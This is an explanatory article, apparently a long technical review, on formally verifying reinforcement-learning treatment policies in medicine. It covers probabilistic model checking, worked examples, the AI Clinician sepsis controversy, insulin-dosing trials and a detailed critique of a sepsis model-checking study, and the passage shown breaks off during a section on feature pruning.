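# Formal verification of healthcare decision policies learned by reinforcement learning

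## What is a learned treatment policy, and what does it mean to verify one?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial or from records of past decisions, which action to take in each situation to maximize total reward. In medicine, researchers have used it to produce rules, called policies, for dosing drugs in intensive care, ordering blood products and steering surgical robots. A policy is often a neural network, so people cannot read it as they would a hospital protocol.

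Formal verification uses mathematics to establish that a system meets a written requirement in every case that a mathematical model covers, including cases nobody thought to test. Engineers have applied it to spacecraft software, device drivers and storm surge barriers. Applied to a learned healthcare policy, it should answer questions such as "how likely is a patient's blood pressure to collapse under this dosing rule?" with a calculated number or a proof.

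### A patient as a Markov decision process

In sepsis, an out-of-control response to infection damages the body's own organs. Every few hours, the team treating a sepsis patient in intensive care decides how much intravenous fluid to give and how much vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Gross (2026) studies these decisions in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, and reinforcement learning (RL) has standard terms for describing them.

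The *state* is the patient's condition as the model records it, including data such as vital signs, laboratory values and age. An *action* is one choice of doses. Gross's model allows five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, which gives 25 actions. The *transition probability* is the chance that a patient in one state, given one action, will be in a particular state at the next step; a review, *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, likens it to a prognosis. The *reward* is a number assigned to an outcome. In Gross's model, it is 1 if the patient survives and 0 if the patient dies, with no intermediate rewards. The review describes a scheme with a reward for each improvement and a penalty whenever the patient worsens or fails to improve. The mathematics favours neither scheme, so the designer chooses one, and training optimises only the chosen reward.

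States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards make up a *Markov decision process* (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and the action. The model therefore treats two patients with identical readings the same way, even if one has been deteriorating for two days and the other is recovering. A modeller can partly correct this by including history in the state, such as the fluid given over the last four hours, but Gross warns that each addition increases the number of states and transitions.

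A *policy* maps what the system observes about the patient to an action. Some policies always give the same action for the same observation, while others select one at random with set probabilities. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted slightly. With Gross's reward and no discounting, that expected total is the probability of survival.

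### Learning without experimenting on patients

Standard RL learns by trial and error, which is acceptable in a board game but not in patient care. *DeepEN* (2025), a system for tube feeding in critical care, assumes that real-time exploration on patients is infeasible.

The learner can instead make its mistakes in a simulator, a program that stands in for the patient or the blood bank. It can also learn from a fixed set of past hospital records without trying anything new, which is called *offline RL*. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* gives safety and ethics as the reasons medical work so often relies on offline RL. The choice between them roughly follows the type of application. According to *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), acute-care papers commonly learn from one or two intensive-care databases,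 while studies of hospital operations use detailed simulators that may leave out how an organisation responds to the policy.

The two can also be combined, because a simulator can be built from records. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems in the field, describes a simple method that finds the recorded cases most similar to a given state and action, then draws the next state and reward from what happened in those cases. Gross's sepsis model is also built from records, with about 17,000 of them reduced to a table of transition probabilities.

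Verification depends on such a table more than learning does. An offline algorithm can learn a policy without explicit transition probabilities, but the verification method that most of the healthcare work below builds on requires them as input.

### Fixing the policy

That method is *probabilistic model checking*. Software takes a model that includes chance and a precisely stated property, then computes how likely the property is to hold across all the model's possible behaviours. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the method to the 1980s, when the aim was to check randomised algorithms. The paper's list of later uses includes verifying pacemaker designs against probabilistic models of the heart.

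For a learned policy the checker needs the MDP, the trained policy and the property. Gross and Spieker, in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, set out how they combine. An MDP by itself has no definite future, since somebody still has to choose the actions. Once the policy makes every choice, only chance is left, and what remains of the MDP is the *induced Markov chain*. The software builds this chain outwards from the initial state. It feeds the state to the policy, reads off the action, notes every state that can follow with a probability above zero, and does the same for each of those until no new states turn up. If the policy is itself random and picks action a in state s with probability π(a|s), the chain moves from s to s′ with probability

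T(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a|s) · Tr(s, a, s′),

where Tr(s, a, s′) is the MDP's own transition probability and the sum runs over the actions.

This procedure suits neural networks because it only queries the policy, state by state, so it works regardless of how many layers and neurons the network has. It also leaves out states that the policy never reaches, which can make the resulting chain small enough to analyse even when the full MDP is too large. COOL-MC, the tool in the title of Gross's paper, automates these steps. Gross and Spieker require the policy to depend only on the current state, and they require states and actions to be discrete, so a continuous infusion rate must first be converted into a handful of dose levels.

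### Writing the property

The usual language for properties is *probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL). A PCTL property pairs a statement about a path, meaning one possible course of events, with a bound on the probability of such paths. The manual page for PRISM's *The P operator*, which documents a widely used model checker, gives the notation. Three forms do most of the work in healthcare:

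- **Eventually**, written F (◇ in most papers). `F died` holds on a path if the patient reaches a state labelled "died" at some point.
- **Until**, written U. `a U b` holds if b becomes true at some point and a is true at every step before that.
- **Step-bounded**, written with a limit on the operator. `F<=200 stockout` holds if a stockout happens within 200 steps.

`P<=0.05 [ F<=200 stockout ]` means that the chance of a stockout within 200 steps is at most 5%, and the checker returns yes or no. With `P=?` in place of the bound, it returns the probability. "Died" and "stockout" are *state labels*, names that someone has attached to all states meeting some condition. The label "low blood pressure" might cover every state with a mean pressure below a chosen cut-off, so the property being checked depends on that cut-off.

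PRISM also accepts an MDP with no policy fixed. `Pmax=?` and `Pmin=?` then give the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy could achieve.

### Four states, worked by hand

Gross gives a toy version of the sepsis model that is small enough to check by hand. Its four states are the start, a middle state in which the patient is still ill, survival and death, and the last two are final. From the start, action a0 leads to survival with probability 0.3 and to the middle state with probability 0.7. Action a1 leads to the middle state with probability 0.4 and to death with probability 0.6. In the middle state the only action is a0, which leads to survival with probability 0.8 and to death with probability 0.2.

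Fix a policy that begins with a0. The calculation runs backwards from the end. A patient in the middle state survives with probability 0.8, so a patient at the start survives with probability

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.3 + 0.56 = 0.86.

Under a policy that begins with a1, the patient can survive only by passing through the middle state, so the probability of survival is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. This is Pmin for the model, and the earlier figure of 0.86 is Pmax, so treatment can move survival anywhere between 32% and 86%. A policy that chose a0 or a1 with equal probability would give 0.59.

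Because patients can get better and then worse again, real models contain loops, and working backwards is not enough. The same reasoning instead gives one linear equation per state, and the software solves the equations together.

Step-bounded properties need a slightly different calculation, which Bacci and Parker (2022) write as a recursion in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The probability of reaching a bad state within k steps is 1 if the system is already there, and 0 if it is not and k is 0. Otherwise, it is the average probability of reaching the bad state within k − 1 steps from each possible next state, weighted by how likely that next state is. The probability of death within one step is 0 under a0 and 0.6 under a1, and within two steps it is 0.14 and 0.68.

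Suppose, for illustration, that a clinician labels the middle state "shock". The until property `!shock U survival`, where `!` means "not", covers patients who survive without going into shock.

| Property | Begin with a0 | Begin with a1 |
|---|---|---|
| Eventually survive: `F survival` | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| Eventually die: `F death` | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| Die within one step: `F<=1 death` | 0 | 0.60 |
| Survive without shock: `!shock U survival` | 0.30 | 0 |

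The reward leaves out the information in the last row. A reward of 1 for survival treats the 30% of patients who recover directly the same as the 56% who go through shock first. More generally, Gross and Spieker argue for model checking a policy after training because rewards are not expressive enough to encode complex safety requirements, many of which temporal logic can state directly.

Bacci and Parker define the verification problem for RL as checking that, from every possible start state, the probability of failure within k steps does not exceed a chosen limit. Software can calculate this probability, but a person has to justify the limit. The a0 policy, for example, passes if the limit for death within two steps is 0.15 but fails if it is 0.10.

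### Networks, proof assistants and shields

*Neural-network verification* examines the network alone. The general property, as given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023), is that for any input in a region X, the network's output lies in a region Y. A clinical version might require that the network never select a zero dose of vasopressor when blood pressure is below a stated limit, whatever the other readings. Such a region contains infinitely many inputs, so they can't all be tested individually. Verifiers instead reason about the whole region at once, either exactly, which takes a lot of computation, or with a conservative approximation, which is sometimes inconclusive. This check needs no transition probabilities, which makes it very attractive in medicine, but without them it covers only one decision at a time and can't show what happens to the patient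 afterwards.

A *proof assistant* is software that checks each step of a mathematical proof written by people. Katoen's university lecture *Model Checking* (2019) names Isabelle/HOL and Coq as examples and notes that the approach applies where the system has the form of a mathematical theory. Equations for how a drug spreads through the body would qualify. A proof of this kind can cover every real-valued drug concentration, whereas a model checker working through a finite list of states would have to round the values. Katoen notes that such proofs require high user involvement, while model checking can run more or less automatically.

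A *shield* checks each action the policy proposes while it is running. If the action is in the set known to be safe in the current state, the shield allows it; otherwise it substitutes one from that set. In the four-state example, the safe set at the start might contain only a0. The shield would then replace a badly trained network's choice of a1, and survival would be 0.86 whatever the network had learned. Gross uses a shield during training to keep the learner away from bad actions while it explores. Bacci and Parker instead verify the finished policy, without constraining its training or its use. A shield can be used without understanding the network, but someone has to work out which actions are safe and prove that they are, which normally still requires a model of the patient.

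### Proof, test and estimate

Testing a policy means running it on a sample of simulated patients and observing the results. Katoen writes that testing is useful for finding bugs but not for showing their absence. One of his examples is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave at least six cancer patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The cause was a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in a particular order, so a sample of runs can easily miss it. Sampling also improves an estimate slowly. In the four-state model, simulating a thousand patients under a0 would put survival at 86%, give or take about two percentage points. A complication that affects one patient in 10,000 would most likely not appear in those thousand runs.

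Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe *statistical model checking*, which answers the same queries by simulation and gives a statistical guarantee of each answer's accuracy, though only with respect to the simulated model.

*Off-policy evaluation* uses records of real patients and their clinicians' decisions to estimate how well a different policy would have done. It typically gives more weight to cases in which the clinician acted as the policy would have. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients like those in the toy model, and its doctors chose a0 for only 100 of them. Those 100 provide nearly all the information about a0, so the margin of error grows to about seven points. The doctors may also have reserved a0 for patients who looked stronger in ways the chart does not record. The estimate would then be too high, and more records of the same kind would not correct it. *The Evidence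 Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* notes that even the sophisticated "doubly robust" estimators, the family that *DeepEN* uses, share the limitations of the recorded state and of the clinicians' behaviour.

Gross presents model checking as a fundamentally different approach that replaces estimates of a policy's value with exact probabilities. This is a fair description of the calculation, since a result of 0.86 has no margin of error given the model. But when a model is built from hospital data, its transition probabilities are themselves estimates from incomplete patient records. The uncertainty that off-policy evaluation reports as a margin of error is still present in the model, but a single exact figure doesn't show it. An exact answer about a model and a rough answer about patients are therefore different kinds of evidence, and neither can replace the other.

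A result from a model checker, network verifier, proof assistant or shield holds only for the model and the property as written. If patients in the middle state really survived 60% of the time instead of 80%, survival under a0 would be 0.72, but the checker would still correctly return 0.86 for the model it was given. The wording of the property matters just as much. In Gross's full sepsis model, "survived" is based on mortality at 90 days, so a patient who dies on day 91 counts as a success, as does one who leaves hospital with severe kidney damage.

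## Why is healthcare a natural target for verified policies?

Verification needs written limits and a believable model of what happens next. Medicine has plenty of written limits, but the quality of its models varies widely, because a blood bank can count its stock while nobody can put a sepsis patient's illness into equations.

### The case for

Treatment is a sequence of decisions, and the harm from an early decision may appear only later. *Reinforcement Learning in Neurocritical and Neurosurgical Care* (Liu, Qiao and Altinel, 2021) describes a patient with a head injury and raised pressure inside the skull. The doctor decides whether to give concentrated sodium, later whether to start mechanical ventilation, and whether to sedate. Most studies compare two treatments at a single point in such a sequence. A model checker examines the whole sequence, so it can catch a dose that looks harmless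 today but causes problems two days later. Trials give limited guidance in intensive care, where 9% of treatment recommendations are based on randomised trials, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*.

Developers may not use trial and error on patients, so they also cannot find a policy's rare failures in the usual way, by running it until they happen. This is probably the best argument for using verification in medicine.

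A single reward also forces awkward trade-offs. The critical-care review describes a system by Prasad and colleagues for deciding when to take patients off a ventilator. Its reward includes a penalty for every extra hour on the machine and a bonus for steady vital signs afterwards. Because these are added together, a policy that saves enough hours can earn a higher total even if some patients become unstable. With properties, a hospital could set a separate limit for each aim, such as at most a 5% chance of instability after weaning and at most a 10% chance of spending over a week on the ventilator, and reject any policy that exceeded either one.

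Healthcare already has much of what verification needs. Diabetes researchers commonly count glucose between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L as in range. For sepsis, *Artificial intelligence in health care* gives the traditional targets as a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg and usually at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram. Such numbers are easy to turn into state labels. Many treatments also come in discrete amounts, such as units of insulin or bags of blood, which suits a model checker. Some processes can also be described by equations. Rabiei, Rempala and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Can Advance Mathematical Biology*, value models built from known biological mechanisms for their structure and interpretability, qualities that a table of transitions counted from hospital records lacks.

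### The case against

Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) note in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* that individuals respond very differently to the same intervention. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians use AI advice on sepsis, calls the influence of treatment on an individual's outcome "largely unknowable", even though treatment clearly matters on average. An MDP represents all this variation as probabilities. Suppose that two-thirds of the patients in some state have a 95% chance of recovery and the rest have a 50% chance. The model assigns everyone the group's average of 80%, although no patient in the group has that chance.

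More measurements might separate the two kinds of patient, but records leave out some of what guides doctors, such as their overall impression of the patient. According to *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, the usual assumption that no such hidden factor biases the results is "rarely true".

Even frequent measurement doesn't guarantee good prediction. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used the records of 12,981 hospital patients to develop a system that includes a model of how glucose responds to insulin. On test patients from the same dataset, the model's predictions were off by 2.13 mmol/L on average, about a third of the width of the target range. A patient with a predicted glucose of 5.5 mmol/L could easily be below 3.9. A proof that a policy never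 takes this model below 3.9 would therefore give little assurance about real patients, unless the property included a wide margin.

The limits for sepsis treatment are in doubt. *Artificial intelligence in health care* reports that a single blood-pressure target increasingly looks wrong, and that doctors still debate the balance between fluids and vasopressors. There are no agreed equations to settle these questions. A team verifying a sepsis policy therefore has to take the transitions in its model, and often the numerical limit in the property it checks, from the clinical practice it hopes to improve.

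### Which decisions suit verification best?

The ranking below is a judgement based on how much of the patient's state a hospital can measure, how well anyone can predict the next state, and whether people agree on the limit.

| Rank | Decision | State | Next state | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stock ordering | Staff can count it | Demand is random, but hospitals record it | Clear: a stockout or an expired unit |
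| 2 | Dosing with known pharmacokinetics | A few concentrations, partly measured | Equations exist, but their constants vary between patients | Often a concentration range |
| 3 | Surgical robot motion | Instrument position known, tissue less so | Good for the instrument, poor for soft tissue | Clear: forbidden regions, though they move with the patient |
| 4 | Intensive-care treatment | Many variables, important ones missing | Mostly estimated from past care | Often disputed |

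Stock ordering comes first because its state is a list of whole numbers and it involves no physiology. Its main weakness is that demand can change after the modeller estimates it.

Pharmacokinetics describes how the body absorbs, distributes and clears a drug. Where good equations exist, a verifier can account for differences between patients by proving the property for a range of clearance rates, for example, instead of for one average patient. Robots have better sensors, but their motion involves many continuous variables at high speed, and tissue that stretches or bleeds is hard to model. Second and third place could easily swap. A slow instrument in a well-imaged cavity may be a better candidate than an insulin policy for people at home, since Wang and colleagues' hospital data do not cover those people's meals and exercise.

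Intensive care ranks last on every measure, yet it has attracted much RL research. The critical-care review found 21 RL papers from 2010 to 2019, 16 of them on drug dosing.

### The AI Clinician

The best known of these is a system for choosing fluid and vasopressor doses, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced in November 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They trained it on MIMIC-III (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a publicly available database covering about 43,000 critical-care patients between 2001 and 2012. After exclusions, they had 17,083 sepsis admissions, all from five units of one American teaching hospital.

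The researchers divided each patient's record into four-hour blocks, covering up to 72 hours around the estimated onset of sepsis, with 48 variables per patient. A clustering algorithm grouped similar blocks into 750 states. The 25 actions were combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, the same grid that Gross's model later used through the ICU-Sepsis benchmark. The researchers estimated transition probabilities by counting how patients moved between states. The reward was +100 for survival at 90 days and −100 for death. They built 500 versions with different clusterings, chose the one with the best estimated performance on held-out patients, and tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals.

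There, the AI policy had an estimated value of 84.5, against 56.9 for the clinicians. If these values were undiscounted, they would correspond to survival of about 92% and 78%, a surprisingly large improvement for a change in dosing. The policy favoured less fluid and more vasopressor. It would have given patients vasopressors 30% of the time, whereas clinicians gave them 17% of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to those the policy recommended. *Precision medicine in sepsis* objects that this association does not show that following the model improves outcomes.

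Jeter and colleagues published a harsher critique in early 2019. In most of their runs, a policy of giving no drugs scored better than the clinicians, and they argued that the bias behind this result also inflated the AI policy's score. They also plotted the blood pressure of one patient with severe hypotension against the doses that their own version of the system suggested.

Liu and colleagues explain how a learned policy can recommend something absurd. Doctors always give concentrated sodium to patients with severely low blood sodium, and some of those patients don't improve, so every bad outcome recorded for this group follows treatment. An algorithm that learns to avoid bad outcomes may choose "no action", because the data include no untreated patients to show how much worse that would be.

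Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied to Jeter's group in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They noted that the critics had trained a different model on only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs, and argued that one patient's chart proves little. They attributed the no-drug policy's high score to the evaluation method, which effectively considered only the healthiest patients, who had needed no drugs. They argued that the AI policy could hardly owe its score to the same effect, because it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. They also called the system "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

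The reply gives a good answer to the charge that the AI Clinician simply withholds treatment. Its defence of the claimed benefit is less convincing, because that figure came from the same evaluation method that could rank treating nobody above treating patients. The reply also says that rare actions were barred. It reports that clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, nearly a third, they had chosen it 5% of the time or less. An uncommon action may still be a good one, but the records provide the least evidence about its effects in these states.

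Jeter's group also wanted the reward to reflect short-term goals such as avoiding low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues replied that improving such short-term measures can worsen long-term survival, which is what matters to patients. By 2026, two of them had doubts about survival as a goal too. *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?* (Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues, 2026) argues that sepsis is sometimes the natural end of a life, and that care should then aim at comfort and dignity.

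Model checking could have settled part of the 2019 dispute. Someone could have labelled which of the 750 states had dangerously low blood pressure, then checked whether the policy gave neither fluid nor vasopressor in any of them. The check would not have shown whether more vasopressor saves lives. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) later defined four clinical hazards for the system, which was a step towards such a check.

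### Policies that have reached patients

A much larger study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), used RL on the records of 14,453 patients in 232 hospitals to learn when to start vasopressin, a second vasopressor that doctors add to norepinephrine. UMEM's *Time to Add Vaso?*, a summary for emergency physicians, reports that the learned rule would have started the drug in 87% of patients, compared with 31% in practice. Patients whose treatment followed the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). *ABC’S of AI*, a guide to reading such studies, urges caution because randomised trials of this class of drug suggest a much smaller effect, with a relative risk of 0.95 and an interval consistent with no benefit.

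The vasopressin study used existing records, so it did not test the rule on patients. The researchers plan to try it in clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*. A randomised trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho is testing the timing of vasopressin, but it compares two fixed thresholds, not a learned policy (*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock*).

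Work on insulin dosing has got further. Wang and colleagues' system, RL-DITR, recommends doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. In a 20-patient study at the bedside, endocrinologists adopted 77.5% of its plans on a second review. The team then ran a five-day trial with 16 patients. Mean daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and time in range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. Time below 3.9 mmol/L barely changed, from 1.2% on the first day to 1.3% on the last. The trial had no control group, so its results don't separate the effect of the policy from that of five days of close attention and hospital meals.

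Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, randomised 149 patients at three Chinese hospitals to insulin doses recommended by software or chosen by senior endocrinologists. They describe the software as AI-based, and it shares researchers, a main hospital and an earlier proof-of-concept trial with RL-DITR, which strongly suggests that it is RL-DITR or a close descendant. Over five days, patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range with the software and 73.6% with the doctors, a difference of 2.7 percentage points (95% interval −2.7 to 8.0). This met the trial's standard for being no worse than the doctors, which allowed a shortfall of up to six points, but it didn't show that the software was better. The trial tested the policy under supervision, with physicians reviewing all 760 recommendations and accepting 752.

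These small studies are the strongest evidence so far from patients treated with an RL policy, but such policies are still far from routine use. None of the studies' safety evidence comes from formal verification. Training a network to stay close to clinicians' doses makes a dangerous dose less likely but does not rule one out, although Wang and colleagues write that learning from those doses helps to "guarantee the safe states".

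A result from a different insulin system is closer to a statement that a verifier could prove. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot trial with six adults in which a small neural network replaced a conventional dosing algorithm. On past data, the network's doses never differed from the conventional algorithm's when glucose was below 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L). Network verification could try to prove this for every possible reading in that range, or at least bound the difference.

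Trials of this size can't rule out rare harm. Ying and colleagues saw no severe hypoglycaemia among the 75 patients assigned to the software, but a true rate of nearly 4% over five days could still produce that result about one time in 20.

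## What did verifying a sepsis treatment policy show?

Unlike the insulin trials, Gross's February 2026 sepsis study used a model, not patients. He computed a survival probability of 0.8751 for a trained neural-network policy, the highest that any policy can reach in that model. He also found that, in nearly every state, the amount of fluid the patient had just received influenced the policy's choice more than any other input. The training method all but guaranteed the survival figure, so it is less impressive than it sounds. The fluid finding may reflect a fault in the policy, as Gross suspects, but it could also come from how the benchmark defines its states and actions.

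### A benchmark made from hospital records

The model is ICU-Sepsis, an MDP that Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas published in *ICU-Sepsis* (2024) so that RL researchers could compare algorithms on a realistic medical problem without applying for access to patient records. It mostly follows the AI Clinician's method, using the same 25 actions and records of about 17,000 patients from the same database. Each cluster of similar records becomes a state with average values for 47 features, such as age, blood pressure and ventilation, and there are 716 states in all. Gross describes all 716 as clinical conditions, but three only mark how an episode ends.

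As in the AI Clinician, the transition probabilities are estimated by counting, which is unreliable for treatments that doctors rarely gave. Choudhary and colleagues therefore treat an action as admissible in a state only if it occurs there more than 20 times in the records, and they remove states with no admissible action.

Inadmissible actions remain available because a lot of RL software expects the same actions in every state, but choosing one has the same effect as choosing an admissible action at random. The designers decided against making such choices lead to death, since that would mean inventing outcomes nobody had observed.

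This is sensible for a benchmark but a problem for verification. If doctors regularly gave only one treatment in a state, the published table gives all 25 actions the same consequences there. A policy could choose the maximum dose of both drugs, and a model checker would calculate its results as if it had chosen the doctors' usual treatment. Gross assumes that every action is available in every state and does not report how often his policy chose an inadmissible one.

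The rule also explains why choosing treatments at random does as well as imitating clinicians in ICU-Sepsis. The best possible policy keeps 88% of patients alive. A random policy keeps 78% alive, and so does the policy that Choudhary and colleagues estimated from the clinicians' own choices. They attribute this to trained doctors seldom making poor choices and the threshold removing the rare ones, which leaves the random policy to choose among reasonable treatments. A safety check on this model therefore excludes most of the dangerous actions.

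The threshold also changes the best achievable result. The AI Clinician's creators had set it at 5. When Choudhary and colleagues rebuilt their model with that value and changed nothing else, the best possible survival rose to 96%, compared with 77% in the records. They suspect that the optimal policy relied on rare actions that had happened to turn out well. This is plausible, because if 78% of patients survive, six in a row will all survive by luck 23% of the time, and an optimiser that searches thousands of combinations of state and action will find many such streaks. When the team deleted admissible actions at random, results varied more in the version with the lower threshold, as one would expect if its best policy depended on a few lucky entries. A threshold of 20 reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

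### Giving the states clinical names

Gross rewrote ICU-Sepsis in PRISM's modelling language and added an admission state, bringing the total to 717 states. Every path starts in the admission state and moves to a patient state with the frequency found in the records, so each computed probability is an average over the mix of arriving patients.

The model represents each state only as an integer. Gross found that writing out all 47 features produced files of several gigabytes, and model checkers ran out of memory while loading them. Integers are enough for a question about death, because someone can label one state "died" by hand, but not for a question about blood pressure, which involves hundreds of states.

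COOL-MC solves this problem by looking up the features behind each integer as it builds a model, then applying labelling rules that the user has written. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) introduced the tool in *COOL-MC* to link Storm, a probabilistic model checker, with OpenAI Gym, a common interface for RL training environments. In the sepsis study, `high_sofa` marks the states in the top quarter for SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), a score of how badly a patient's organs are working, and "low blood pressure" marks those in the bottom quarter for mean pressure. Both labels are relative to other patients and not based on clinical cut-offs. The same lookup gives the neural network its 47 inputs each time it chooses a dose.

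### What no policy can change

Before training anything, Gross used Storm to compute the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy could achieve in the whole MDP. A dash in the table marks a bound he does not give.

| Outcome | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 0.633 | 0.8751 |
| Survive without ever having a high SOFA score | 0.2986 | 0.4667 |
| Die without ever having a high SOFA score | 0.0504 | – |
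| Have a high SOFA score at some point | 0.4428 | – |
| Have low blood pressure at some point | 0.5274 | – |
| Have a high SOFA score and high lactate together | 0.2047 | 0.4145 |
| Have a high SOFA score and low blood pressure together | 0.1865 | – |
| Die without ever having low blood pressure | 0.0532 | – |

(Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, among other causes.)

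The top row agrees with the 0.88 that Choudhary's team had computed by a different method, which helps confirm that Gross encoded the benchmark correctly. Gross takes the 24-point gap between the best and worst policies as evidence that treatment matters. The gap would probably be wider in reality, because the worst policy in this model can choose only among treatments that doctors gave fairly often.

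Each bound comes from a separate calculation, so a different policy may achieve each one. A policy that reaches 87.5% survival may not also have the lowest possible rate of low blood pressure. The bounds still constrain one another. Under any policy that reaches 87.5% survival, at most 46.7% of patients can survive without a high SOFA score, so at least 40.8% must survive after one or more periods of severe organ dysfunction.

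Gross describes low blood pressure as unavoidable for 52.74% of patients. This number includes everyone who already has low blood pressure on arrival, which treatment can't prevent. Since the first step in the model is the admission itself, the query `Pmin=? [ F<=1 low_bp ]` would give the share of patients who start out that way. Without that share, we can't tell from the table how much of the 52.74% arises during treatment. The same is true of the other rows about reaching a bad condition.

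Gross also writes that at least 5.04% of patients die without a high SOFA score "even under the most favorable policy". The bound is correct, but the policy that attains it might be a terrible one, because a policy can lower this number by making patients sicker before they die. Those patients then have a high score and no longer count. A lower number is better only if clinicians would always want less of the event being measured.

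The ceiling on survival would have been about eight points higher if the benchmark's designers had kept the old threshold, so the disease itself probably doesn't set that limit.

### Training towards a known answer

When Storm computes the maximum survival probability, it also produces a policy that achieves it. Gross trained a neural network to copy that policy's choices, a method called *behavioural cloning*. The network had four layers of 512 neurons, and he trained it with 65 passes through pairs of patient features and the optimal policy's actions.

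The network then trained on 25,000 simulated patients with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an RL algorithm that adjusts a policy in small steps. A shield compared each action the network proposed with the set of all actions that were equally optimal in the model. If the proposed action was not in that set, the shield substituted a random member of it. Gross included the RL stage to let the network explore alternatives to the cloned choices, but the shield restricted those alternatives to equally optimal actions.

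The network began as a copy of the optimal policy and trained only with optimal actions. The final check gave a survival probability of 0.8751 and a death probability of 0.1249, which matches the optimum to four decimal places. Choudhary and colleagues trained PPO on the same benchmark without a teacher or a shield, and with a table instead of a network. Its survival probability settled at 0.86 after about 387,000 simulated patients.

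The match shows that the network had learned to reproduce the model checker's solution, because the shield was used only in training and the checking procedure queries the network directly. It isn't evidence that RL can discover a good sepsis policy, since the model checker had already found one, and it is very weak evidence of safety. Gross calls the result a safe policy, but the only rule the shield enforced was "choose an action that maximises survival in the model". That rule used none of the labels for organ failure or blood pressure. A shield with a separate clinical purpose might, for example, have blocked any action that raised the chance of shock above an agreed limit, even if this lowered the chance of survival.

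The method also reduced the model's size less than it can in other cases. The induced Markov chain has 35,045 transitions, compared with 112,821 in the full MDP, but both have 717 states because a patient can reach any of them under the trained policy.

Judging by those counts, the benchmark may offer little choice of treatment. The chain has one action per state, with about 49 transitions each. An MDP with 25 separate actions of that size in every state would have around 876,000 transitions. The full model has about an eighth as many, which is consistent with a typical state having only a few distinct treatments.

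### What the policy prescribes

To describe the treatment as well as survival, Gross labelled each state with the action the network chose there. The most common choice was no treatment, in 32.4% of states, followed by maximum fluid with no vasopressor (20.4%) and the next-highest fluid level with no vasopressor (14.9%). The policy gave maximum doses of both fluid and vasopressor in only 2.8% of states. These percentages count every state equally, regardless of how many patients enter it.

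The model checker can convert them into statements about patients:

- 21.59% of patients survive without the policy ever prescribing fluid or vasopressor.
- 54.14% receive maximum fluid with no vasopressor at some point.
- 10.29% receive maximum doses of both at some point.

These numbers are the most useful part of the exercise because an intensive-care doctor can judge whether they are plausible. A doctor might ask why a fifth of the people in a sepsis unit would recover with neither treatment. Those patients could have been mildly ill, or the policy could have chosen "no treatment" in some states where that action was inadmissible and the model substituted another action without reporting it.

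Gross mentions but does not answer a better question, which is how likely the policy is to withhold vasopressors from a patient with low blood pressure. The AI Clinician's critics wanted to know something very similar in 2019. The published shares don't answer this question. At least two-thirds of states get no vasopressor and about a quarter have low blood pressure, so the two groups could overlap heavily or not at all. COOL-MC already has both labels, and the query would take one line.

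Another one-line query would address a worry that Choudhary and colleagues raise about their own benchmark. Vasopressor doses should change gradually, because abrupt changes can cause high blood pressure or a disturbed heart rhythm. A policy that considers only the current state has no reason to avoid them. In PCTL, X means "at the next step", so

`P=? [ F (vp0 & P>=0.1 [ X vp4 ]) ]`

gives the probability that a patient reaches a state where the policy gives no vasopressor but has at least a 10% chance of giving the maximum four hours later. Gross does not report a check of this kind.

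### One input above the others

Gross used two methods to find out which inputs the policy depended on. One is *feature pruning*, which *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) had combined with model checking. It sets every connection from one input into the network to zero, rebuilds the induced chain and recomputes the property's probability. Any change in the probability measures how much that input mattered for that property. In that paper's tests on simple games, removing one coordinate of a passenger's location did not affect whether a simulated taxi finished two jobs, but removing one position coordinate in a collision-avoidance game cut the chance of staying safe from 0.68 to 0.25.

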